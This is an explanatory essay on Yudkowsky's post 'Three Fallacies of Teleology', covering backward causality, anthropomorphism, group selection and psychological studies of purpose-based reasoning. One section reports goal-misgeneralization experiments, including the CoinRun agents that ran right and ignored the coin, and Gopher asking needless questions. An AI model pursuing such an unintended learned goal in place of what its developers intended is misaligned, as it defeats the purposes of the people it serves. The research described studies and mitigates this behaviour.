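# Yudkowsky's "Three Fallacies of Teleology": Errors in Reasoning About Purpose

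## What the 2008 post says and the terms it uses

Teleology means explaining a thing by its purpose, as when someone says that rain falls so that crops can grow, or that a driver turned left to reach a shop. The first explanation is bad and the second seems good, and philosophers and biologists have long argued about how to tell good explanations of this kind from bad ones. "Three Fallacies of Teleology" is a short contribution to that argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and errors of reasoning. He published it on 25 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The post later moved with his others to the forum LessWrong.

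The post is one of a long run of near-daily essays on minds, evolution and AI. Yudkowsky introduces it as a follow-up to *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which he had published three weeks earlier, on 4 August 2008. That essay discussed biologists who had expected predators to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. They had in effect asked what a sensible person would do and expected evolution to do the same. He added that the essay had "a fairly heavy subtext" about Unfriendly AI, his name for AI whose aims turn out badly for people. He says he then took up teleology to describe a much more general form of the same mistake.

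### Aristotle's four causes

Yudkowsky starts from Aristotle, who distinguished four senses of the Greek word *aition*. Translators usually render it as "cause", but the Greek word is broader, and "explanation" is often closer. The post's example is a bronze statue. Its material cause is the bronze, and its formal cause is the shape that makes the bronze a statue. Its efficient cause is what brings it about. Modern readers think of the sculptor, but Aristotle named the art of bronze-casting and treated the individual sculptor as one instance of it. The final cause is the end, or *telos*, for which the statue exists, such as honouring a god.

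Of Aristotle's four causes, the efficient cause is closest to what "cause" means in English today. Aristotle ranked knowledge of the telos, or final cause, highest. Yudkowsky instead treats the efficient cause as primary and a final cause as, at best, a convenient shorthand for it.

Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, a history of these terms, note that "teleology" can mean either a form of explanation or the thing being explained, which is behaviour that seems directed at a goal. A bird's migration is teleological in the second sense, whatever explains it. Yudkowsky criticises the form of explanation.

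The related word "teleonomy" comes from the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who introduced the adjective "teleonomic" in a 1958 chapter on adaptation. Biologists could hardly describe an animal without mentioning what its organs were for, but such descriptions were distrusted because they seemed to imply that the goal itself produced the organ, so that fish would have swim bladders because they need to stay level in the water. Pittendrigh wanted a word that let biologists describe end-directed systems without treating goals as efficient causes. The philosopher Samir Okasha writes in *Goal attributions in biology* that the term also served to distinguish such descriptions from the discredited idea that evolution itself unfolds according to a plan.

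Later writers used the word "teleonomy" in different ways. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr reserved it for processes that run on a program, such as the one in an animal's DNA. George Williams used it for the study of what traits are for. Yudkowsky uses it for explanations that account for a trait by what earlier copies of it did, never by what it will do. The word was slightly old-fashioned by 2008. Dresow and Love place its heyday in the 1960s and 1970s and consider it largely unnecessary now.

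### Selection without a mind

Natural selection is the standard example of a process that produces apparent purpose without anyone intending it. Organisms differ in ways they pass on to their offspring. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves, so variants that reproduce more become a larger share of the population over the generations. No step requires foresight. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023) stresses that the process is wasteful, since a population has to produce many more variants than can persist, and a good fit with the environment emerges only after the fact.

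Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, has a similar structure. The system makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The rule can be as simple as checking whether a program runs. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. People choose the task and the rule for their own purposes, but the algorithm makes its adjustments using only the scores of past attempts.

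Among other differences, natural selection changes the make-up of a population, while reinforcement learning usually alters a single system step by step. But each has a selection criterion, meaning whatever it keeps or strengthens. This is reproductive success in natural selection and reward in reinforcement learning. Neither process requires the thing under selection to know or care about the criterion.

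Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" as an umbrella term for any process that pushes outcomes into a narrow set, with or without a mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post from September 2008, he recounts how he arrived at the idea. When he had only human intelligence and natural selection to compare, it was easy to think of them as opposites. A third case, from a story he was writing, led him to generalise. In the story, a device used backward causation, fixing a later event and thereby constraining the earlier events that led to it. Intelligence and natural selection also narrow outcomes, but through causes that come before those outcomes.

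The last term is the Mind Projection Fallacy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes named in the late 1980s. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) describes two forms of the error. A person may mistake the creations of his own imagination for real properties of nature, or his own ignorance for an indeterminacy in nature. Jaynes was mostly worried about probability, and about colleagues who spoke of randomness as though it were a property like mass, but his first example was the personification of nature, with one god in charge of the weather and another of the sea.

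Yudkowsky had already broadened the idea in *Mind Projection Fallacy*, a post dated 11 March 2008 in its LessWrong rerun. His example, as reprinted on Read the Sequences, is the old magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist has treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any observer would register, like her height, when it depends on who is looking. Nothing in the alien's evolutionary history would make it interested in her.

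### The three fallacies

With these terms in hand the post's list is short. Yudkowsky gives it in this order: backward causality, anthropomorphism, teleological capture.

Backward causality is the fallacy of treating a future event as a literal cause of an earlier one, as if an animal's future chewing made its teeth grow. Yudkowsky holds that an end can affect earlier events only through something that already exists, such as a driver's mental picture of the supermarket.

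Anthropomorphism means attributing goal-directed behaviour to something that has no goals. A person can make this mistake without imagining a spirit inside the thing. For example, they might work out how water could get to the bottom of a hill and then expect the water to take that route.

Teleological capture is the error of inferring someone's motive from the supposed purpose of their act. It assumes that if X is for Y, anyone who does X must want Y. For instance, someone learns why motherly love evolved and concludes that mothers really want to spread their genes.

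Yudkowsky defines the third fallacy as the Mind Projection Fallacy applied to telos, in which purpose seems to be built into an object or event when it belongs to some agent who wants something. The supposed purpose may come from "some agent, or optimization process, or maybe just statistical tendency". The fallacy is often paraphrased more narrowly, as confusing what a designer intended with how the artifact works. For example, it would be a mistake to infer that a kettle is trying to boil water because its manufacturer built it to do so. None of Yudkowsky's own examples involves a designer. They include motherly love, charity explained away as a bid for status, and a person who decided that the meaning of life was to increase entropy because the universe does so consistently.

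### Older complaints about purpose in biology

Biologists had already discussed much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026), Mayr identified four reasons in 1988 why talk of purpose in biology remained controversial. It seemed to imply a special life-force (vitalism), require future causes, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to mindless things.

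Mayr reports these "traditional objections" in order to answer them, and they are other people's views, not his own. Long extracts from the 1988 book, which Junger (1993) posted to a mailing list in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, show this. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, goes through a similar list and calls its assertions invalid.

| Complaint | Mayr's answer | Nearest point in Yudkowsky's post |
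|---|---|---|
| Vitalism | Fair against vitalists such as Henri Bergson and Hans Driesch, but not against Darwinians | None |
| Backward causation | The goal sits in a program that exists before the behaviour starts | Backward causality, with almost the same remedy |
| Conflict with mechanism | Programs run on ordinary physics and chemistry | No separate fallacy; Yudkowsky takes it for granted that physical causes suffice |
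| Mentalism | Biologists can say "goal-directed" and leave out "purpose" and "intention" | Anthropomorphism |

Mayr and Yudkowsky treat backward causation very similarly. Mayr locates the goal of an animal's behaviour in a program that the animal already carries, so nothing in the future has to act on it. Yudkowsky says the future end must be "materially represented in the past". The running water in Yudkowsky's post also has a precedent in Mayr, who declined to call a river teleological merely because it flows into the ocean. Mayr instead used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end point by natural law and have no goal, like a rock that falls down a well.

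Yudkowsky's contribution on anthropomorphism is mostly psychological. Mayr worried about the vocabulary biologists use, while Yudkowsky describes how people can use their own planning ability to make a prediction without noticing, even when they phrase it without any obviously mental words.

Teleological capture has no row of its own in the table, though Mayr drew a closely related distinction elsewhere. In 1961 he separated the proximate causes of a behaviour, such as the physiological cues that send a swallow south, from its ultimate cause, the advantage that migration gave the swallow's ancestors. Capture is roughly the mistake of treating the ultimate cause as the swallow's motive. The third fallacy is therefore probably the most original of the three, but it is a new use of a distinction that biologists already had.

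Many philosophers of biology have kept the language of purpose and tried to justify it. In an influential 1973 analysis, Larry Wright argued that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This isn't circular if the effects that explain a trait occurred in earlier generations. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, among others, tied the idea explicitly to natural selection.

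The resulting accounts distinguish a function from a lucky use. Noses hold up spectacles, for example, but no one has a nose for that reason. The accounts are also meant to explain malfunction, since a heart that fails to pump still has pumping as its function. Not everyone accepts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Cummins defines a part's function by its contribution to what the whole system can do, without reference to history.

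The conflict with the post is partly a matter of labels. Yudkowsky calls the selection story teleonomy and contrasts it with teleology, whereas Dresow and Love describe the same story as causal, historical and teleological. But Yudkowsky also writes that people commit the Mind Projection Fallacy every time they speak of the purpose of an event, when they should speak of some agent who desires its consequences. That seems too strong if it covers functions as well. On the selection accounts, a biologist who says that the heart is for pumping blood is reporting a fact about the history of hearts and isn't projecting anything. Teleological capture is still an error, because a function in this sense implies nothing about what anyone wants.

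### Reception

The post drew little discussion, with 14 comments listed on LessWrong compared with 143 for the essay Yudkowsky had published the day before. One reader thought the first two fallacies already covered the third. This is doubtful, because mothers do have goals and the mistaken account of their love doesn't place a cause in the future, so the third fallacy can occur without either of the others. Another reader defended asking what an emotion evolved for, as a guide to when to resist it. The reply was that such an argument persuades only people who already accept its conclusion.

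Some years later, LessWrong members reread the posts in order in a series called "Rerunning the Sequences". Their thread on this one turned into a long exchange about Aristotle's ethics. The best-informed objection in both discussions concerned the first fallacy. Readers who knew Aristotle said that his final causes had never involved the future causing the past.

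## Backward causality: treating a future result as a cause

Saying that human teeth grow because of chewing, taken literally, treats a future result as a cause, since people can chew only once they have teeth. The explanation is tempting because teeth grow with great regularity into a shape well suited to biting and chewing, which is very unlikely to be an accident. But teeth are also a cause of chewing, so a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect would contain a loop, with the arrow from chewing to teeth pointing from the future to the past.

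Natural selection removes the loop because the chewing that helps explain a child's teeth happened generations ago, among the child's ancestors. Those whose teeth chewed well ate better and left more offspring, who inherited the genes that had built those teeth. The same genes build teeth in a child today, and the child then chews. Each cause in this chain, which Yudkowsky would call teleonomy, comes before its effect. The child's own future chewing plays no part, so even a child who will never eat solid food grows teeth.

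### The drive to the supermarket

Purposeful action by a person seems harder to explain without the future. A driver on the way to a supermarket makes each turn for the sake of being there later. Yudkowsky answers by listing what is present in the driver when the wheel moves:

- a representation of herself arriving at the supermarket
- a mental map of the streets, which may differ from the streets themselves
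- a planning process that searches for a route which, on that map, ends in arrival
- the nerves that turn the plan into movements of her hands

Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives the same account of someone who exercises for the sake of health. Her present idea of future health, together with her other beliefs and desires, causes the exercise, not the future health itself.

Yudkowsky accepts that people will keep using a shortcut. If a left turn leads to the supermarket and Mary wants to go there, an observer can predict that she will turn left. The longer version assumes that Mary wants to be at the supermarket, that her map resembles the observer's, and that she plans in much the same way. Both versions give the same prediction as long as Mary's map is right. If she is mistaken about where the supermarket is, an observer using the longer version can predict her mistake. Taken literally,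 the shortcut implies that her future arrival would cause her to take the correct turn anyway.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky's term for this is that the efficient cause has "screened off" the telos. One fact screens off another when, once an observer knows the first, the second adds nothing to a prediction. Let A be the turn a driver makes, B her belief about where the shop is, and L its true location. Then

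P(A | B, L) = P(A | B)

Given the driver's belief about where the shop is, the shop's true location doesn't change the probability of a turn. This assumes that she wants to reach the shop, and that its location can affect the turn only through her belief.

Suppose a shop moves overnight from the street on the left of a junction to the street on the right. The next morning 100 drivers set out for it, and 80 of them have not heard about the move. An observer who considers only the drivers' purpose, which is to reach the shop, predicts 100 right turns. An observer who considers where the drivers believe the shop is predicts 80 left turns and 20 right turns, which is correct if the drivers act on their beliefs.

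The day before, the shop was on the left, all 100 drivers knew it, and all 100 turned left. So a driver who believes the shop is on the left turns left on both days, wherever the shop really is. The true location does help an observer who knows nothing else to predict turns, since right turns rise from 0 to 20 in 100 when the shop moves. But they rise only because some drivers learned of the move. Once the observer knows what a driver believes, knowing the location doesn't improve the prediction. Predicting from purpose usually works because on an ordinary day nearly everyone knows where the shop is.

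A later arrival can still be evidence about the turn. Suppose that 2 of the 20 drivers who know about the move turn left out of habit. An observer who knows only that a driver is one of those 20 should put the chance of a right turn at 90%. If the observer then learns that the driver reached the shop a minute after the turn, the chance rises to 100%. The arrival is informative because it is an effect of the turn. Yudkowsky's claim is about prediction, before anyone can have observed the arrival.

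### Where purpose and history disagree

Explanations based on purpose and on past causes usually lead to the same prediction, so Yudkowsky uses taste as a case where they conflict. If the purpose of taste buds is to obtain nutrition, people today should crave what their diets lack, such as vitamins and fibre. If taste buds are the product of selection on what earlier humans ate, people should crave what was scarce then, such as sugar and fat. Yudkowsky cites the sales of candy bars as evidence for the second explanation.

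Yudkowsky had described the mechanism in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Most animals cannot work out that eating fat now will help them survive the winter and breed in spring, but an animal that enjoys fat does not need to. Over many generations, selection favoured brains that found such food rewarding, because the reward was correlated with reproduction in the conditions of the time. Conditions have since changed for many people, but the taste for fat has stayed much the same.

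Candy sales are casual evidence, and a defender of purpose could reply that perhaps the purpose of taste buds was always to obtain sugar and fat, so they are doing their job. But the defender can know this only by first looking at the history, and so can no longer use the purpose alone to make a prediction. The example counts against predicting a trait from its present benefits, but not against accounts that already define a trait's function by its past effects.

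### The coin experiment

An early AI experiment produced a similar conflict. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to the end wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, they tested the agents with the coin in random places.

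The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it had an unintended goal. Someone predicting from the designers' purpose would have expected the agent to head for the coin. The training history gave less reason to expect this, because running right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward.

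Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept going through. "Move right" therefore fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall". They also found that when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

A prediction from past causes has to include the learner's tendencies as well as its rewards. In another test, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fitted seeking yellow things and seeking lines equally well, so something about the learning system must have favoured colour.

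The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins on the way. Their own method first had the agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. It then compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible goals. After a person chose one and the agent trained further on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

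The effect also occurs outside games. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask about. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first".

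Including a small share of varied examples doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested agents in three maze tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). With ordinary training, agents in two of the tasks followed the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third task, 1% was enough. The team also tried methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods usually did better, but they could also fail when the distinguishing levels were very rare.

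Brown and Young (2026) provide the most direct test of predicting an agent's behaviour from its history, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. In a larger set of 298 agents, a simple model of the training history predicted which of two objects an agent would choose in new mazes, and it did so better than a version that used only the last stage of training. Even when whoever trains an agent last has a clear purpose for it, that purpose is an incomplete guide to what the agent will do.

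This result is limited because Brown and Young used one kind of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages also did almost as well as the full one. Shape mattered more than colour in their agents, the reverse of the gem test, which is another sign that the details of the learner matter.

None of these experiments shows that the agents represent a goal the way Mary does. Shah and colleagues say that their definition requires no inner representation or desire. Determining whether a system seeks reward as such requires separate tests.

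### What Aristotle meant

Yudkowsky introduces backward causality through Aristotle, but admits he is unsure whether Aristotle believed in it. Readers who knew Aristotle's texts said that he did not. One gave the example of a shovel, whose final cause is to dig even if it never does. The final cause therefore cannot be a future act of digging. Another reader explained that, for Aristotle, an animal develops towards a mature form inherited from its father. That form already exists in the father, so nothing in the future has to cause the development.

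The scholarship broadly supports these readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aristotle's telos as internal to the organism, in contrast to Plato's view that a divine craftsman directs things towards an external good. Garson says Aristotle can be read either as claiming that final causation is a real and separate kind of causation, or as describing what a good explanation has to mention. The second reading is more generous and involves no backward causes. The first leaves unclear what an end adds to the physical processes that build a tooth, but that does not imply that the end lies in the future.

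The objection is therefore right about Aristotle, but anyone who really thinks that future chewing makes teeth grow is still mistaken. The post gives no evidence of how many people think this.

### Desires that are about the future

The same reader who defended Aristotle made a deeper objection. The longer explanation of Mary's turn relies on her desire to be at the supermarket, her planning, and her predictions, which all refer to the future. Without mentioning her goal, it would be hard to say why she turns back after going the wrong way, or what would count as success. On this view, Yudkowsky has hidden the teleology in words like "desire" rather than removed it.

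The answer is that a representation of a future event can have effects before the event happens, and even if it never happens. Suppose an invitation to a June wedding arrives in May and leads guests to buy train tickets that month. If the couple later call off the wedding, the guests have still bought the tickets, because the cause was the invitation, which already existed in May. Mary's desire works in the same way. She turns round because she has compared where she thinks she is with where she wants to be, and both the belief and the desire are present states of her brain.

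The point is clearer when the goal does not exist. People searched for El Dorado, a city of gold that never existed. Their journeys were as purposeful as a trip to a supermarket, but they could not have been caused by an arrival that never happened. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal-object, and it is a difficulty for any theory that explains purposeful behaviour by a link to the actual goal.

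Goals that don't exist are a problem for a theory that Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed in 1943. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they held that purposeful behaviour in animals and machines is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which means that the system keeps correcting its own errors. This works well for a missile that homes in on the heat from a real target. It works less well for the search for El Dorado, which didn't exist and so gave off no signal to follow. An explanation in terms of representations avoids this problem because a representation, such as a map, can show a city that doesn't exist.

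The reader is still right that the longer explanation is teleological in the ordinary sense, because it mentions a goal. Yudkowsky has removed the future cause but kept the purpose. The complaint can be taken further by asking what makes a brain state a representation of the supermarket. Garson notes that a representation can misrepresent, much as an organ can malfunction, and that some philosophers therefore explain representation in terms of function. This brings purpose back at a lower level, but if function rests on past selection, it does so without a future cause.

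Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, argues for the minority position that explaining purposeful action requires either deeply rethinking the traditional view of concepts or taking backward causation seriously, and possibly both. According to Garson, the standard account appeals instead to a person's prior representations, and the examples above give no reason to abandon it.

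### Roads as well as minds

Yudkowsky writes that if he knew a driver's exact state of mind, he could predict the car's trajectory. A reader objected that he could not, because the road might be blocked, the driver might crash, and even gusts of wind affect how she moves the wheel.

This is correct, and the sentence in the post is too strong. Including the surroundings among the present causes fixes it. If W is the state of the road and everything else that affects the driver at the junction, the formula becomes P(A | B, W, L) = P(A | B, W). A closed street that changes the turn is part of W, because it is already closed when the driver turns.

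The objection also shows that the timing of B matters. Suppose the shop has put up a large sign at the junction pointing right. An observer who knows only what the drivers believed at breakfast would predict 80 left turns, but many of those drivers will see the sign and turn right. The shop's true location helps predict their turns again, because it affected what they saw after breakfast. The same happens later in the trip, when a driver who turned left finds an empty building and turns round. In each case the location affects the driver through what she sees, and the cause still comes before the effect. The formula holds for beliefs at the moment of the turn, so predicting the whole journey requires updating those beliefs along the way.

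### Least action

In some laws of physics, a path seems to depend on where it ends. According to Fermat's principle, light travelling between two points takes the quickest route, which can make it look as if the light knew where it was going. Light from a lamp to a pebble under water, for example, bends at the surface. It moves more slowly in water, so it saves time by covering more of the distance in air.

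The principle of least action extends the idea to moving objects. For each possible path between a given start and end, a physicist subtracts the potential energy from the kinetic energy at every moment and adds up the differences over the whole trip to get the action. The object takes a path where small changes to the path would make almost no difference to the action, and often it is the path with the least action.

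Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and it returns to the same height 2 seconds later. The principle takes those two endpoints and gives a path that starts at 9.8 metres per second and peaks at 4.9 metres. But a physicist can begin with the speed instead. A ball that leaves the hand at 9.8 metres per second and loses 9.8 metres per second of upward speed every second follows the same path and returns after 2 seconds. This second calculation moves forward one instant at a time and does not use the ball's return as an input.

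We can't tell from the equations alone which description gives the causes, because we can also run them backward from the landing to the throw. Intervening in the flight is more informative. If someone catches the ball after 1.5 seconds, the landing never happens, yet the first 1.5 seconds of the flight are unchanged. The physicist supplied the landing point to set up the problem.

Quantum mechanics offers a further explanation for light. In Richard Feynman's formulation, every possible path contributes to the result. Contributions from paths close to the one given by Fermat's principle reinforce each other, while the rest largely cancel, so no route has to be selected in advance.

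## Anthropomorphism: predicting a mindless process by planning on its behalf

Suppose rain falls near the top of a hill and someone wants to know where the water will go. They might ask how the water could get to the bottom. They picture possible routes down the hillside, discard those that hit dead ends, and expect the water to take the one that reaches the lowest point.

Yudkowsky's second fallacy is in the last step, where the person mistakes a plan for a prediction. The plan comes from the ability people use to find a way from where they are to where they want to be. Yudkowsky describes this as using the brain as a black box, because the person gets an answer without noticing the search that produced it.

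On a smooth slope the prediction is correct, since every step towards the bottom is also a step down. It fails when a hollow is in the way. Suppose the floor of the hollow is 60 metres above the valley and the lowest point of its rim is at 62 metres. A planner would go over the rim, because a climb of 2 metres allows a descent of 62. The water collects in the hollow and forms a puddle, because it can't look ahead to the valley and nothing pushes it up the side. More rain may eventually make the hollow overflow, but the puddle may dry up first. The post calls such traps "local maxima", but they are local minima of height, meaning points lower than everything immediately around them.

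Thinking that water runs downhill in order to be at the bottom is enough to cause this mistake. Yudkowsky considers "in order to" mentalistic language, even though it names no feeling or wish, because it prompts people to plan for the water. He makes a similar point about "could". A planner labels a place as somewhere it could go if some series of choices leads there, but water makes no choices. He suggests asking instead what in the water's immediate past and surroundings would make it move, which he thinks takes deliberate effort.

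### Foxes, rabbits and beetles

It is more tempting to imagine a planner behind evolution than behind water, because evolution produces things that look planned. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky names Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee among the biologists who, before 1966, expected predators to limit their own breeding. He uses foxes and rabbits in place of the species in dispute. If the foxes breed freely, they may eat all the rabbits and then starve. A person managing the foxes would limit their breeding.

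But restraint by one fox leaves more rabbits for every fox nearby, including those with the most cubs, so genes for restraint become rarer within a group. The biologists' answer was group selection. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, restrained groups might survive while the others starve, and then colonize the empty territory.

This is possible, but the conditions are strict. Restraint can spread only if

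C/B < F_ST

Here C is the number of surviving cubs a fox loses by holding back, B is the number its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between the fox and those neighbours. If a fox loses one surviving cub by holding back and its neighbours raise four more as a result, their relatedness has to be above 1/4, the value for half-siblings.

Yudkowsky also cites a simulation. In the starting case, altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, and a group of pure altruists is twice as fit as a purely selfish group. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die.

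| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting case | Altruists and selfish individuals both persist |
| Groups of 50 | Selfishness takes over |
| Cost of 6% | Selfishness takes over |
| Half the benefit | Selfishness takes over or is in a large majority |

When altruism reduces the altruist's fitness by more than 10%, it requires groups of only about five members. Yudkowsky thinks this is implausible for foxes and adds that real predator and prey populations crash all the time.

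In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory. He kept flour beetles in separate populations and repeatedly chose which populations would found the next round, favouring those with many beetles in one treatment and those with few in another. After nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

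A person asked to design beetles that live in small populations would probably have them lay fewer eggs. Yudkowsky reports that adult beetles selected for small populations instead evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues also describe more cannibalism in the lines selected for small populations, and less in the lines selected for large ones. Cannibalism has an advantage over laying fewer eggs because it benefits the beetle that does it as well as keeping the population small.

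In a comment headed *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader objected that the beetles prove group selection, since the populations did become small. The reader is right that selection between groups worked. But Wade was selecting for small populations, and any inherited trait that kept them small would have met that criterion, so no one could tell which trait would evolve just from knowing that group selection was at work.

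Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, also on Read the Sequences, explains why nobody expected cannibalism. A tribe facing a food shortage might agree on one child per couple. Its members would not think of having as many children as possible and then eating each other's. Brains are efficient because they never generate most of the options their owners would rank low. But a human brain ranks options by human preferences. Selection may favour an option no human would consider, so a biologist can compare every option that comes to mind and still miss the right one.

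He also argues that the mistake is hard to correct because people rarely say outright that evolution will do something because they would do it that way. When told that evolution doesn't work as they do, they tend to find a new argument for the same conclusion, and he thinks group selection was such an argument. This claim is about the private reasoning of particular biologists, but the only works his two essays cite for the episode are scientific papers on group selection. The biologists may instead have underestimated how strict the conditions for group selection were.

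Selection between groups still has defenders, who usually call it multilevel selection. One of them, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, describes William Muir's experiment on hens in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14 Group Selection in the Laboratory*. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had done well by attacking their cagemates. Production rose by 160% in six generations when he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages.

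Breeding restraint can evolve too. Goldsby and colleagues kept self-copying computer programs in groups and copied the groups whose members did the widest variety of tasks. In groups made up of several lineages, programs that did the best-rewarded tasks evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let the other lineages survive. To predict whether restraint will evolve, we need to know how strongly groups compete and who benefits, not just that restraint would be good for the group.

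### How common the habit is

Psychologists have found that people readily accept purposes in nature, even when trained to reject them. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false. Some had to answer quickly, and others had no time limit. The key explanations gave natural things a false purpose. Boston University, where the researchers worked, gives the example "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe".

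The scientists accepted more of these statements under time pressure, although they remained accurate on control statements. Time pressure had the same effect on undergraduates and on members of the public who were about the scientists' age, and both groups accepted more false statements about purpose overall than the scientists did. But in a second study the scientists did no better than professors of English and history. A long education seems to weaken the habit, whether or not it is in science.

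Most participants in such studies came from societies with a long tradition of belief in a creator, which might explain the results. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 105 students in Beijing (*Cultural influences on the teleological stance*). Each student judged 100 sentences, and those in the fast condition had at most 5.3 seconds for each. Time pressure increased errors by 14% on sentences that gave false purposes and by 6% on the control sentences. The students reported little belief in gods, and those who believed more did not make more errors.

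Rottman and colleagues conclude that people see purpose by default and suppress the tendency with effort. The support for this is moderate. The difference between the two kinds of sentence was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers mention several successful replications and an unpublished failure. They also gave the students a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word's meaning. If rejecting false purposes takes the same kind of self-control, students who did well on this task should have made fewer errors, but the researchers found no such relationship.

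Another objection is that the researchers may be misreading the answers. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that a person who says trees are for birds to live in may be describing a relationship from the bird's point of view, and need not believe that anyone designed the trees. Birds nest in pines, eat harmful insects and spread the trees' seeds. This reading would help explain why people in some Indigenous communities endorse such statements even though they know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults.

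The Chinese results do not clearly support this account. Studies have found that Chinese adults pay more attention than Americans to relationships between things, so the account seemed to predict that they would accept more purpose statements. Rottman and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite. But comparing countries is a rough test of an idea about what individuals mean by their answers.

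Either way, these experiments measure which explanations people accept, while Yudkowsky's claim is about how people make predictions. Someone could agree that trees produce oxygen for animals without planning anything on a tree's behalf. A more direct test would show people a model hillside with a hollow and ask where the water will stop. If Yudkowsky is right, people who have just read that water runs downhill in order to reach the bottom should predict more often than others that it will get there.

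### When it is justified to attribute a goal

To avoid the fallacy, we need a way to tell which things have goals. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe became wider. The rock stops water as well as a plug designed for the job, so we can't tell the two apart by looking only at results.

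Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change over repeated trials will start going left. The mouse will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four. These changes in behaviour are evidence that the mouse is trying to get the cheese.

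The same test separates water from a driver. Suppose a driver wants to reach a valley floor, and water seems to want the same. Both come to a fork where the left branch slopes down and the right branch climbs. At first the left branch leads to the valley, and both take it. Then a landslide blocks the left branch further along, so that it ends in a hollow, and a new cutting takes the right branch down to the valley after a climb of a few metres. A driver who has heard about these changes goes right, but the water still goes left because nothing at the fork itself has changed.

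If it keeps raining, the hollow may fill until water backs up to the fork and spills over the rise on the right. The water would do this even if the far side held only another hollow, so the spill is not a change of plan, though it can look like one. A driver who knew about the second hollow would not climb the rise. The test for planning has to change what an action leads to without changing the immediate forces, since anything moves differently if it is pushed differently.

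The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits a decision, their method can mislabel what that decision controls. For example, a sluice gate that opens whenever a field would otherwise flood may look like an agent if the model leaves out the gatekeeper.

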